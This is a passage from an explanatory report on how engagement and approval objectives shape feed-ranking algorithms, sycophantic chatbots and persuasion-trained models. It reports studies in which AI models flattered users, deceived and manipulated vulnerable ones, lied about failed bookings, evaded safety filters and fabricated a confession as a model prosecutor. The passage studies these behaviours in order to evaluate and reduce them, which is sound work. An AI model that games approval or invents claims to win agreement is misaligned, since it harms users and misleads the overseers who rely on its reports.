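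The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier, because platforms test whether users come back. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They rated ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18).

Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same twenty or so tweets per user by what users said they wanted. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest scorers made up the feed. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing the other side's tweets, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The pool was tiny, and the engagement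 ranking had picked about half of it, so a platform choosing from all its posts might get different results.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw as they used X. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After a three-day baseline, a browser extension re-ranked the treatment groups' feeds for a week. A language model checked each political post for eight antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

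In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts and raised exposure by 23%. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated supporters of the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, while people who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years' change in American partisan hostility. Anger while using the feed also fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first experiment and rose by about 5 in the second, but there was no significant effect on emotions in a survey the day after the experiment.

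In an experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to demote hostile posts and found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on the site. They suggest that demoting such posts would have a limited effect on engagement, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle this. The like rate was 4.15% with hostile posts demoted and 4.96% in the control group, a difference that a platform would care about if it were real.

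The researchers also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking formula may therefore bring hostility into the feed simply by favouring political posts, even if hostility itself doesn't draw more reactions.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the whole feed. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points (20%) higher in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point (3%) higher. The share of posts from news organisations was 15.5 points (58%) lower.

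The effects on attitudes depended on which feed people had used before. Among users of the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their partisanship and their feelings towards the two parties didn't measurably change. Among people already using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

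The accounts people follow may explain the difference. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who hadn't switched. They would still see those posts if the ranking were turned off.

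X's 2026 formula could produce the same effect without a long horizon. It predicts several reactions, including whether the person will follow the author. If that reaction has a positive weight, the formula gives higher scores to posts likely to lead to follows, and each follow changes what the person sees from then on.

Gauthier and colleagues also use this mechanism to explain an older null result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Like the second half of Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, that study removed the ranking for people who already had it, so it couldn't show how the ranking had affected them when they first used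 it.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 1,200 of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen that setting, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. The researchers also had to rely mostly on participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed.

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on feelings towards the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found none. But Piccardi and colleagues tested a more targeted change. They removed nearly all of one kind of hostile post, whereas Gauthier and colleagues replaced the whole feed.

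### Why the feed favoured one side

Gauthier and colleagues did not establish why the ranked feed favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months, so a deliberate rule is possible. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk wouldn't need one, because a model trained on reactions learns to favour posts that provoke anger, which keeps people on the platform, and right-wing populists provoke a lot of it. The researcher's argument is not a test, but an earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues gives it some support. That study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners.

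Someone with the logs could compare conservative and liberal posts that have the same predicted reactions. If the feed ranks them equally, the tilt toward conservative posts comes from the predictions or from how posts are selected for ranking. If conservative posts still rank higher, a later adjustment or filter is favouring them.

### What remains unknown about lasting change

Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues did so while participants were still on their assigned feeds. Neither study shows whether the changes in attitude last for months after people return to a common feed.

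People who post also adapt to the ranking. If angry posts reach more readers, people may write more of them, and both the treatment and control groups will see those extra posts. An experiment that changes only a few thousand readers' feeds can't measure this effect. Milli and colleagues add that ranking influences whom people follow, so over time even the chronological feed reflects the ranked one. Comparing the two feeds could then understate the ranking's effect.

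These experiments also changed what people saw without changing how the system was trained. They are evidence that a feed can change people, but they can't show that training rewards the system for changing them.

### Signs to look for and the data they need

An assessor inside the company can trace most problems to a stage, provided the logs include the posts that people never saw.

| Sign | Data needed | Likely source |
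|---|---|---|
| Angry posts are already unusually common among the candidates | Candidate lists and a sample of all eligible posts | Retrieval |
| Angry posts lose their lead when the same predictions get different weights | Predictions for every candidate, with dated weights | The objective |
| The model overestimates reactions to angry posts but not to calm ones | Predictions and outcomes for posts shown at random | A habit, or less often a learned goal |
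| Recalculated scores don't reproduce the order people saw | Scores, filters and later adjustments | An undisclosed rule or a fault |
| The feed gives up reactions now and gains more from the same people later | Whole sessions, the training reward and its horizon | An influence incentive that the system has learned to use |

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement tends to show the ones its model overestimates, so checking predictions only on those posts is misleading. If a thousand posts each have a 5% chance of a reply, the model might, purely by chance, predict 7% for half of them and 3% for the rest. The feed shows the first half, and 5% of those posts get a reply. The model seems to overestimate replies, although its errors are random. To avoid this, the company can fill a small share of slots at random and check the predictions for those posts.

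If the model still overestimates reactions to angry posts in those slots, the next step is to retrain it on fresh data. Retraining should remove the overestimate if it is only a habit. If the retrained model overestimates reactions to another kind of provocative post, the assessor has a reason to investigate whether the model has learned a goal.

Outsiders have much less to work with, even when the code is public. *A Code-Level Audit of X* examined the older repository that X opened in 2023 and updated in 2025. The auditors started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. They found 13 points where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. In the parts that filter and rank posts, they could often see only a call to an outside system or a component's name. They also found 36 references to parameters in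 code that the current system no longer used, which readers could mistake for further gaps.

X's later releases fill some of these gaps. The August code includes the weights, and outsiders can run the ranker, according to an interview with X's product chief Keith Coleman quoted on Slashdot. But the trained model in the May release is a miniature version, so its predictions may not match those in the live feed. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X is still withholding the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop people from evading them. According to the code audit, outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

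The EU's Digital Services Act also lets vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU when they need it to study systemic risks. The Act neither mentions nor excludes source code. These platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which researchers can compare with the ranked feed.

For a feed like X's, researchers would find it most useful to request the lists of candidate posts with the predictions for each, the weights and their dates, the outcomes for posts shown at random, and the length of each live test and the metric that decided it. To study lasting change, they would also need the platform to randomly assign new accounts to a ranked or chronological feed and record whom they follow. After some months, the platform would move both groups to the same feed, and the researchers would survey them again much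 later.

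## Judging a chatbot trained on user approval

An assessor can read the weights in X's ranking formula, but training a chatbot produces no such list, only a network that has learned to do what its reward favoured. The assessor has to find out how people's approval was used in training, then test the chatbot's answers. The most likely fault is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

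### How approval gets in

Developers commonly show a paid rater two answers to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. A common version assumes that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a - r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The flattering answer then earns about 0.2 more. A chatbot trained hard on this reward won't flatter people 55% of the time. It will flatter them at nearly every opportunity, unless something else in the reward outweighs the 0.2.

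Users' own ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, cost the developer nothing, but they carry an extra risk. As Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater, so training can exploit only the weaknesses that most raters share. But the chatbot may remember pages of conversation with a user, so training on that user's ratings could also exploit weaknesses particular to them.

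Approval also gets in through the outer loop, when a company chooses between finished versions by live test.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. Before launching a new model, it tests it on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

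Other details about ChatGPT come only from journalists. A reader's published notes quote the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* on GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. People involved in the training told the newspaper that GPT-4o learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. If that is right, users were responding to something other than better reasoning, perhaps flattery or clearer writing.

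Some makers of chatbots for companionship or emotional support have published their methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models built to be engaging, whose reward combines a preference model with models that predict users' behaviour from live data. The developers rely mainly on the preference model because behavioural data stays noisy even after filtering. Williams and colleagues cite a paper from Chai Research and an interview with the head of Replika as evidence that both companion apps optimise for user feedback.

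*SAGE* (2026) covers Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. The method changes the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, but not the underlying model. In each cycle, the company tries up to three clinically reviewed prompts on real users. It rejects any that do worse on its safety or sycophancy tests, then adopts whichever of the rest most increases the share of people who return the next day. The tests are a safeguard, but a prompt that passed them could still be adopted because it made people slightly more dependent on Ash.

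### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

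As with the reply weight in a feed's formula, a small shift in the balance between rewards can be enough to tip the result.

The update's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the users who tried the new model liked it. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Despite these impressions, the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

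*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees said that users in the live test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people. Three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about its testers, unless the discussion never reached the formal review.

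After launch, users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to its late-March version, which was among the last couple of updates that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. The rollback therefore restored a milder form of the same fault. An assessor who had used the March version as the baseline would have underestimated the problem.

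In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Rewarding long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it can also encourage making people dependent, since someone who depends on a chatbot may report being satisfied with it for months.

Nothing in the episode requires a learned goal. The reward favoured agreement and the model supplied it, so a wrong objective is explanation enough.

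### What repeated training on ratings can teach

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains on users' ratings again and again. Doing this to real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so they used language models to play the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- A person with a problem such as gambling talks to a therapy chatbot.
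- A customer asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot receives the error message.
- Someone is unsure whether to try something risky.
- Someone asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, it answered a batch of users played by a second model, which rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs, to make the thumbs-up answers more likely and the thumbs-down answers less likely. The updated chatbot went into the next round.

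When every simulated user rewarded bad answers, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work to sell was like a temporary loan. It is surprising that this happened so quickly given the model's safety training, though not that it happened, since the researchers had prompted the simulated users to reward such answers.

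In a more realistic version of the therapy task, most users rewarded good advice and only a minority were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while advising everyone else properly.

A chatbot can raise its average rating by targeting gameable users even if they are a tiny minority. Suppose, for illustration, that gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, encouragement raises its average rating only when more than about 55% of users are gameable. But if it can identify the gameable users, it can encourage only them and raise its average however few there are. If they make up 2% of users, the average rises from 7.92 to 8.02. The company would see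 a slight rise in satisfaction, and nearly every conversation it sampled would look fine.

At first, the chatbot could tell users apart from character notes that described some as gullible or overdependent on it. The researchers then tried less obvious cues in tests where half the users were gameable. When the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Without notes, and with only subtle differences in what users wrote, it struggled to tell them apart after one message but not after two. When the opening messages were identical and only users' later replies differed, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

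The colour result looks like a habit, because the chatbot responds to a cue. The identical openings come closer to a learned goal of winning approval, because there the chatbot had to adapt to each user's replies. A sharper test would pair the finished chatbot with a user who likes red but dislikes encouragement. If it had learned to pursue approval, it would stop encouraging that user during the conversation.

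The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the therapy and political tasks, the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

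In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model missed this, although the researchers had told it that customers couldn't see the errors. The new tactic isn't strong evidence of a learned goal, because the veto operated throughout training and the training process may have found the substitute. The evidence would be much stronger if a chatbot switched tactics by itself after training had ended.

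Published tests missed most of the damage. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) had shown that language models tend to echo users' beliefs, and Williams and colleagues tested their own chatbots with Sharma's questions. Training often left the scores unchanged, and the therapy chatbot trained with 2% of users gameable scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety examples improved scores but didn't make the therapy chatbot much safer.

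Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it planned to endorse a restaurant owner's methamphetamine use partly to keep him coming back.

These experiments show what behavior such training produces when some users are gameable, but not how common such users are. The setting was also artificial, with a booking tool that always failed. However, the same harms emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people (Wen et al., 2024), in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions.

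### How people respond to agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models from seven developers and then tested its effects on people. Across three sets of prompts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One set contained 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

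These rates count only answers that took a clear side. The median model took one on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so the 47% leaves out most of its answers. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts where the human verdict went against the writer, so even an impartial judge who sometimes made mistakes would seem lenient by comparison. But occasional mistakes are unlikely to explain siding with the writer half the time.

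The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to either support or criticise them.

In the live chats, people who used the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Telling people that an AI wrote the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't weaken its effect on their judgement.

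People also rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back (13% more likely in the live chats). A developer who trains on ratings therefore rewards replies that make people less willing to apologise, and a developer who chooses versions by return visits releases the version that gives more of them. A company that fixed this when its competitors had not could expect lower ratings and fewer return visits, which is why Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct the problem and call for behavioural audits before release.

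The experiments included no neutral reply because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. Some of the preference may therefore be a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. The participants also only said they would return. In OpenAI's live test of HH, users actually did come back more often, although HH differed from the older version in other ways too.

### Whether approval is still a fair guide

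Defenders of using approval as a reward can reply that people mostly approve of what helps them. OpenAI, for example, argues that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This is probably right for coding questions, since bad code fails when the user runs it. The argument is much less convincing for advice about a quarrel, where the user can't check the answer and the other person isn't there to object.

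Measurements from 2026 fit this distinction. On his blog, software developer Willison quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It classified 9% of all the conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

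Anthropic's overall rate of 9% can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' figures to show progress, because Anthropic assessed its own product on whatever users happened to ask, while Cheng and colleagues deliberately included hard cases. The differences between topics are more informative. The rate for relationships, which Cheng and colleagues studied in their experiments, was nearly three times the overall rate.

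The evidence of improvement is better at OpenAI, where GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, though OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

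The commercial pressure remains. In October 2025, ChatGPT's head told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, devoted users protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold, Fortune (2026) reported. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, still used GPT-4o each day. Most people seem able to do without it, but the experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that the risk falls on small groups of users.

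### How to test for it

The simplest test uses matched prompts that differ only in the user's stated view. For factual questions, the assessor can ask each one four ways, as Sharma and colleagues did: with no opinion, with the user suggesting the right answer, with the user suggesting a wrong one, and with the user doubting the right one. Accuracy should hardly change. For advice, the assessor can describe one dispute and vary only whether the user thinks they behaved well. Suppose the chatbot endorses the user's conduct 60% of the time when the user defends it and 35% when the user regrets it. With 400 prompts of each kind, the gap is 25 points, give or take about 7.

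A chatbot that reassures everyone would show no gap. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who admits doing something wrong and is told they did what was right for them. The reply flatters the user even though it contradicts their stated view. The assessor therefore also needs an outside standard, such as verdicts from people who read the dispute without knowing which side was asking.

Longer conversations need a separate test. A simulated user objects to a sound answer several times without giving a reason, and the assessor records whether the chatbot gives way and at which turn. The simulated user offers a good new argument in a comparison group, because a chatbot that never changes its mind is also faulty. The assessor should run both versions with the memory feature on and again with it off, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

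Evaluators also have to split results by how vulnerable users are. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 75% of vulnerable users and 1% of everyone else, and 2% of users are vulnerable, the overall rate is about 2.5%. A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 vulnerable ones, so evaluators do better to test equal numbers from each group and report the two rates separately.

Choosing the groups is harder. The MIT Media Lab, in research with OpenAI, found worse outcomes among people who were prone to attachment, saw the chatbot as a friend or used it for long periods each day. These are only correlations, but they suggest which users to simulate. The favourite-colour experiment shows that a chatbot may rely on a cue nobody would think of. A company can avoid having to guess the cue by using its logs to find people who gave a thumbs-up to answers that independent reviewers considered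 harmful. It can then send the chatbot identical requests with different users' histories attached and compare the advice. Outsiders can't do this without the training data.

If the chatbot fails any of these tests, the developer should retrain it from the same starting point without the user-feedback reward. If the flattery disappears, that reward was responsible. If it remains, the cause is something else, perhaps the paid raters' preferences or the original training text, and removing the thumbs data won't fix it. OpenAI's two accounts of the April update don't include this comparison, so they can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

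## Judging a system trained to persuade buyers, voters and readers

Companies that train chatbots on user approval hope that users approve of answers that help them. A company that trains a model to sell headphones wants the sale, just as a campaign wants the vote. A model trained for either purpose has an influence incentive by design, because it is built to change what people choose. An assessor therefore has to look at its methods, and especially at whether training has made it less truthful.

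The reward is usually outcome-only, so it ignores accuracy. This doesn't always make dishonesty profitable, and it helps to work out when it does.

### When training favours a falsehood

Suppose an honest sales message succeeds with probability $h$ and a message with an invented claim succeeds with probability $f$. If the model invents something in a share $q$ of its messages, its average reward is $qf + (1-q)h$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the log-odds of inventing a claim, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, in proportion to

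$$q(1-q)(f-h).$$

Training a system to persuade people makes invented claims more common if they persuade better than honest ones, and rarer if they persuade worse.

The size of the change depends on how often the model already invents claims. With $f-h = 0.1$, the expression is 0.009 for a model that invents a claim in one message out of ten, and 0.0001 for a model that does so in one out of a thousand. The second model learns to lie about 90 times more slowly at first. But the training pressure toward lying grows as lies become more common, so a model can seem honest for much of its training and then change quickly. Earlier safety training that makes lies rare may only delay this change.

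Training a system to persuade tends to reward lies when listeners can't check a claim before they choose. Lies are also easy to produce. If a product description supports only five selling points, a model can invent a sixth that answers the customer's exact objection. The incentive can reverse if the company waits a month and subtracts returned products from the reward, because a false claim about battery life may then lose more reward than it gains.

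### Pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou tested this kind of training on three tasks: selling electronics, writing campaign speeches, and writing social media posts about the news. They call the result *Moloch's Bargain*, meaning competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing, taken from Amazon product descriptions, biographies of congressional candidates, and CNN and Daily Mail articles. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to these sources.

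GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by rejection fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the winning messages, and by text feedback, which also teaches it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then ran the probes, which are fixed questions about whether each text contains a particular fault.

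In the table, a gain of 6.26 means the trained model won 56.26% of contests against its untrained version. The last two columns give the percentage of texts that the probes flagged before and after training.

| Task | Model and training | Gain | False or unsourced claims | Other fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | +0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | |
| | Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | |
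| | Llama, rejection | +6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | |
| | Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | +2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | Populism 26.69 → 30.01 |
| | Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | Populism 26.69 → 29.87 |
| | Llama, rejection | +4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism 23.02 → 24.45 |
| | Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | Populism 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | +5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 | Unsafe advice 1.60 → 1.69 |
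| | Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 | Unsafe advice 1.60 → 1.86 |
| | Llama, rejection | +2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 | Unsafe advice 0.98 → 1.24 |
| | Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 | Unsafe advice 0.98 → 1.37 |

Two of the three best-known comparisons from this work combine results from different training runs. For sales, the abstract sets a 6.3% increase beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where pitches flagged as deceptive rose by only 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the abstract sets Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside increases in disinformation (22.3%) and populism (12.5%) from a Qwen run that gained 2.4% in votes. The social media figures both come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5% in engagement while its disinformation rose by 188.6%.

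Relative changes also make small increases in rare faults look large. Under text feedback, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 39.6%, from about 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 13. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the increase in Qwen's social media posts with unsourced figures, from about 17 to 49.

The probes are cruder than their names suggest. In the elections and social media tasks, "disinformation" means any number that doesn't appear in the source. This definition catches a post that put the death toll of a bombing in Quetta at 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. It would also flag a correct number from another source and miss a lie that contained no numbers.

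El and Zou compared each probe with human labels on 20 examples. Most probes agreed well with the labels, but the one for unsafe advice missed four of the ten posts that people objected to. A sample this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which alone would explain nearly all the pitches flagged for the untrained Qwen. If training also makes the writing more enthusiastic, and enthusiasm causes false alarms, then false alarms account for part of the measured increase.

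Llama's social media posts are the exception, because their engagement rose while disinformation fell, from 7.78% to 5.53% under text feedback. The untrained Llama often added numbers of its own, and this audience may not have liked them. If so, $f$ was below $h$, and the same outcome-only reward made the model more accurate.

Several results changed when the researchers replaced the characters in the simulated audience with short demographic profiles. Populism still rose by 19.3% on average and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe advice fell by 5.7%. The harm therefore depends on what the listeners like, and a test with one simulated audience doesn't reliably predict the results with another.

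El and Zou also tested 49 pairs of product descriptions on real people, who chose between one written by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. The trained version won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its simulated result. The significance test treated every choice as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. Still, the result suggests that training a model on simulated customers can make it more persuasive to real ones.

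In this experiment, falsehood looks more like a by-product of the training than something required for winning. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 descriptions from the trained model would contain a flagged claim, so people must have preferred most of them for other reasons. Qwen's sales results also support this reading, because misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales.

The method also limited how far the models could change. If the untrained Qwen misrepresented 0.91% of products, about 19 of the 2,048 pitches it wrote for training were misleading. With so few, choosing winners once gives misleading claims little chance to become more common, but a company that repeats the cycle every week gives them many chances. Each run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating it would take little computing. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's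 election data but accepted their sales and social media data.

### A model prosecutor that invents evidence

Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle at every step. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to argue as prosecutors, using cases from real criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. They trained on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100. Each case came with a numbered list of evidence, which made invented facts much easier to identify than in an open debate.

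The prosecutor, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, made three speeches to a juror played by a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. After each speech, the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability, $\mu_3$ is the final one and $r_f$ is a score for using the right format. Whether the defendant was really guilty made no difference to the reward. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A stubborn one started at 0.1, with instructions to require overwhelming evidence.

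Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned. Four distort the facts: false information, misrepresenting real evidence, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the rules for reaching a verdict, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude. The 31 permitted strategies include time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear, so a model could pass this audit and still be manipulative.

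After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both moved the stubborn juror by 0.86 on average, up from 0.49 and 0.37 respectively. Since the juror started at 0.1, both brought it close to certainty. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and the number of invented claims rose from about one to more than six. Nearly every game against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% of games when Qwen3-4B trained against the neutral one.

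In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the first speech, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and pointed out that nobody had confessed. Although the trained Qwen3-4B had been prompted to be honest about what it presented, it responded by citing a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist in any year the trials cover.

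This tactic was unusually effective because the juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence revealed was "always true". The juror therefore had to discount weak arguments but accept strong evidence, even if the prosecutor had invented it. The experiment is good evidence about what training does when nobody can check a claim, as when a shopper reads about a product that isn't in front of them. It is weaker evidence about arguments with an informed opponent, such as a real defence lawyer, who would ask to see the confession.

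Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games in which the two models argued under varied instructions, and measured how each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief after adjusting for differences in case, model and prompt. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also positively associated with success, as was anchoring, which uses an early piece of information as a reference point. The reward did not favor honest persuasion over dishonest persuasion.

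The trained models also made up more claims in two settings outside their training, persuading a buyer to view a house and a patient to follow nutrition advice. Qwen3-8B's invented claims more than doubled there. This could be a habit carried over from training or a sign that the models try to make people believe them by any available means, and the increase alone doesn't show which.

One reservation is that the models tested were small. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B, but it is still far smaller than leading systems. They also cite a business benchmark in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. This is evidence that large models can use such tactics too, but it doesn't measure what training on a persuasion reward would add.

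### Whether the model knows it is inventing

An invented confession could be a lie or a mistake. The difference matters for the remedy, because better fact-checking might help only if the confession was a mistake.

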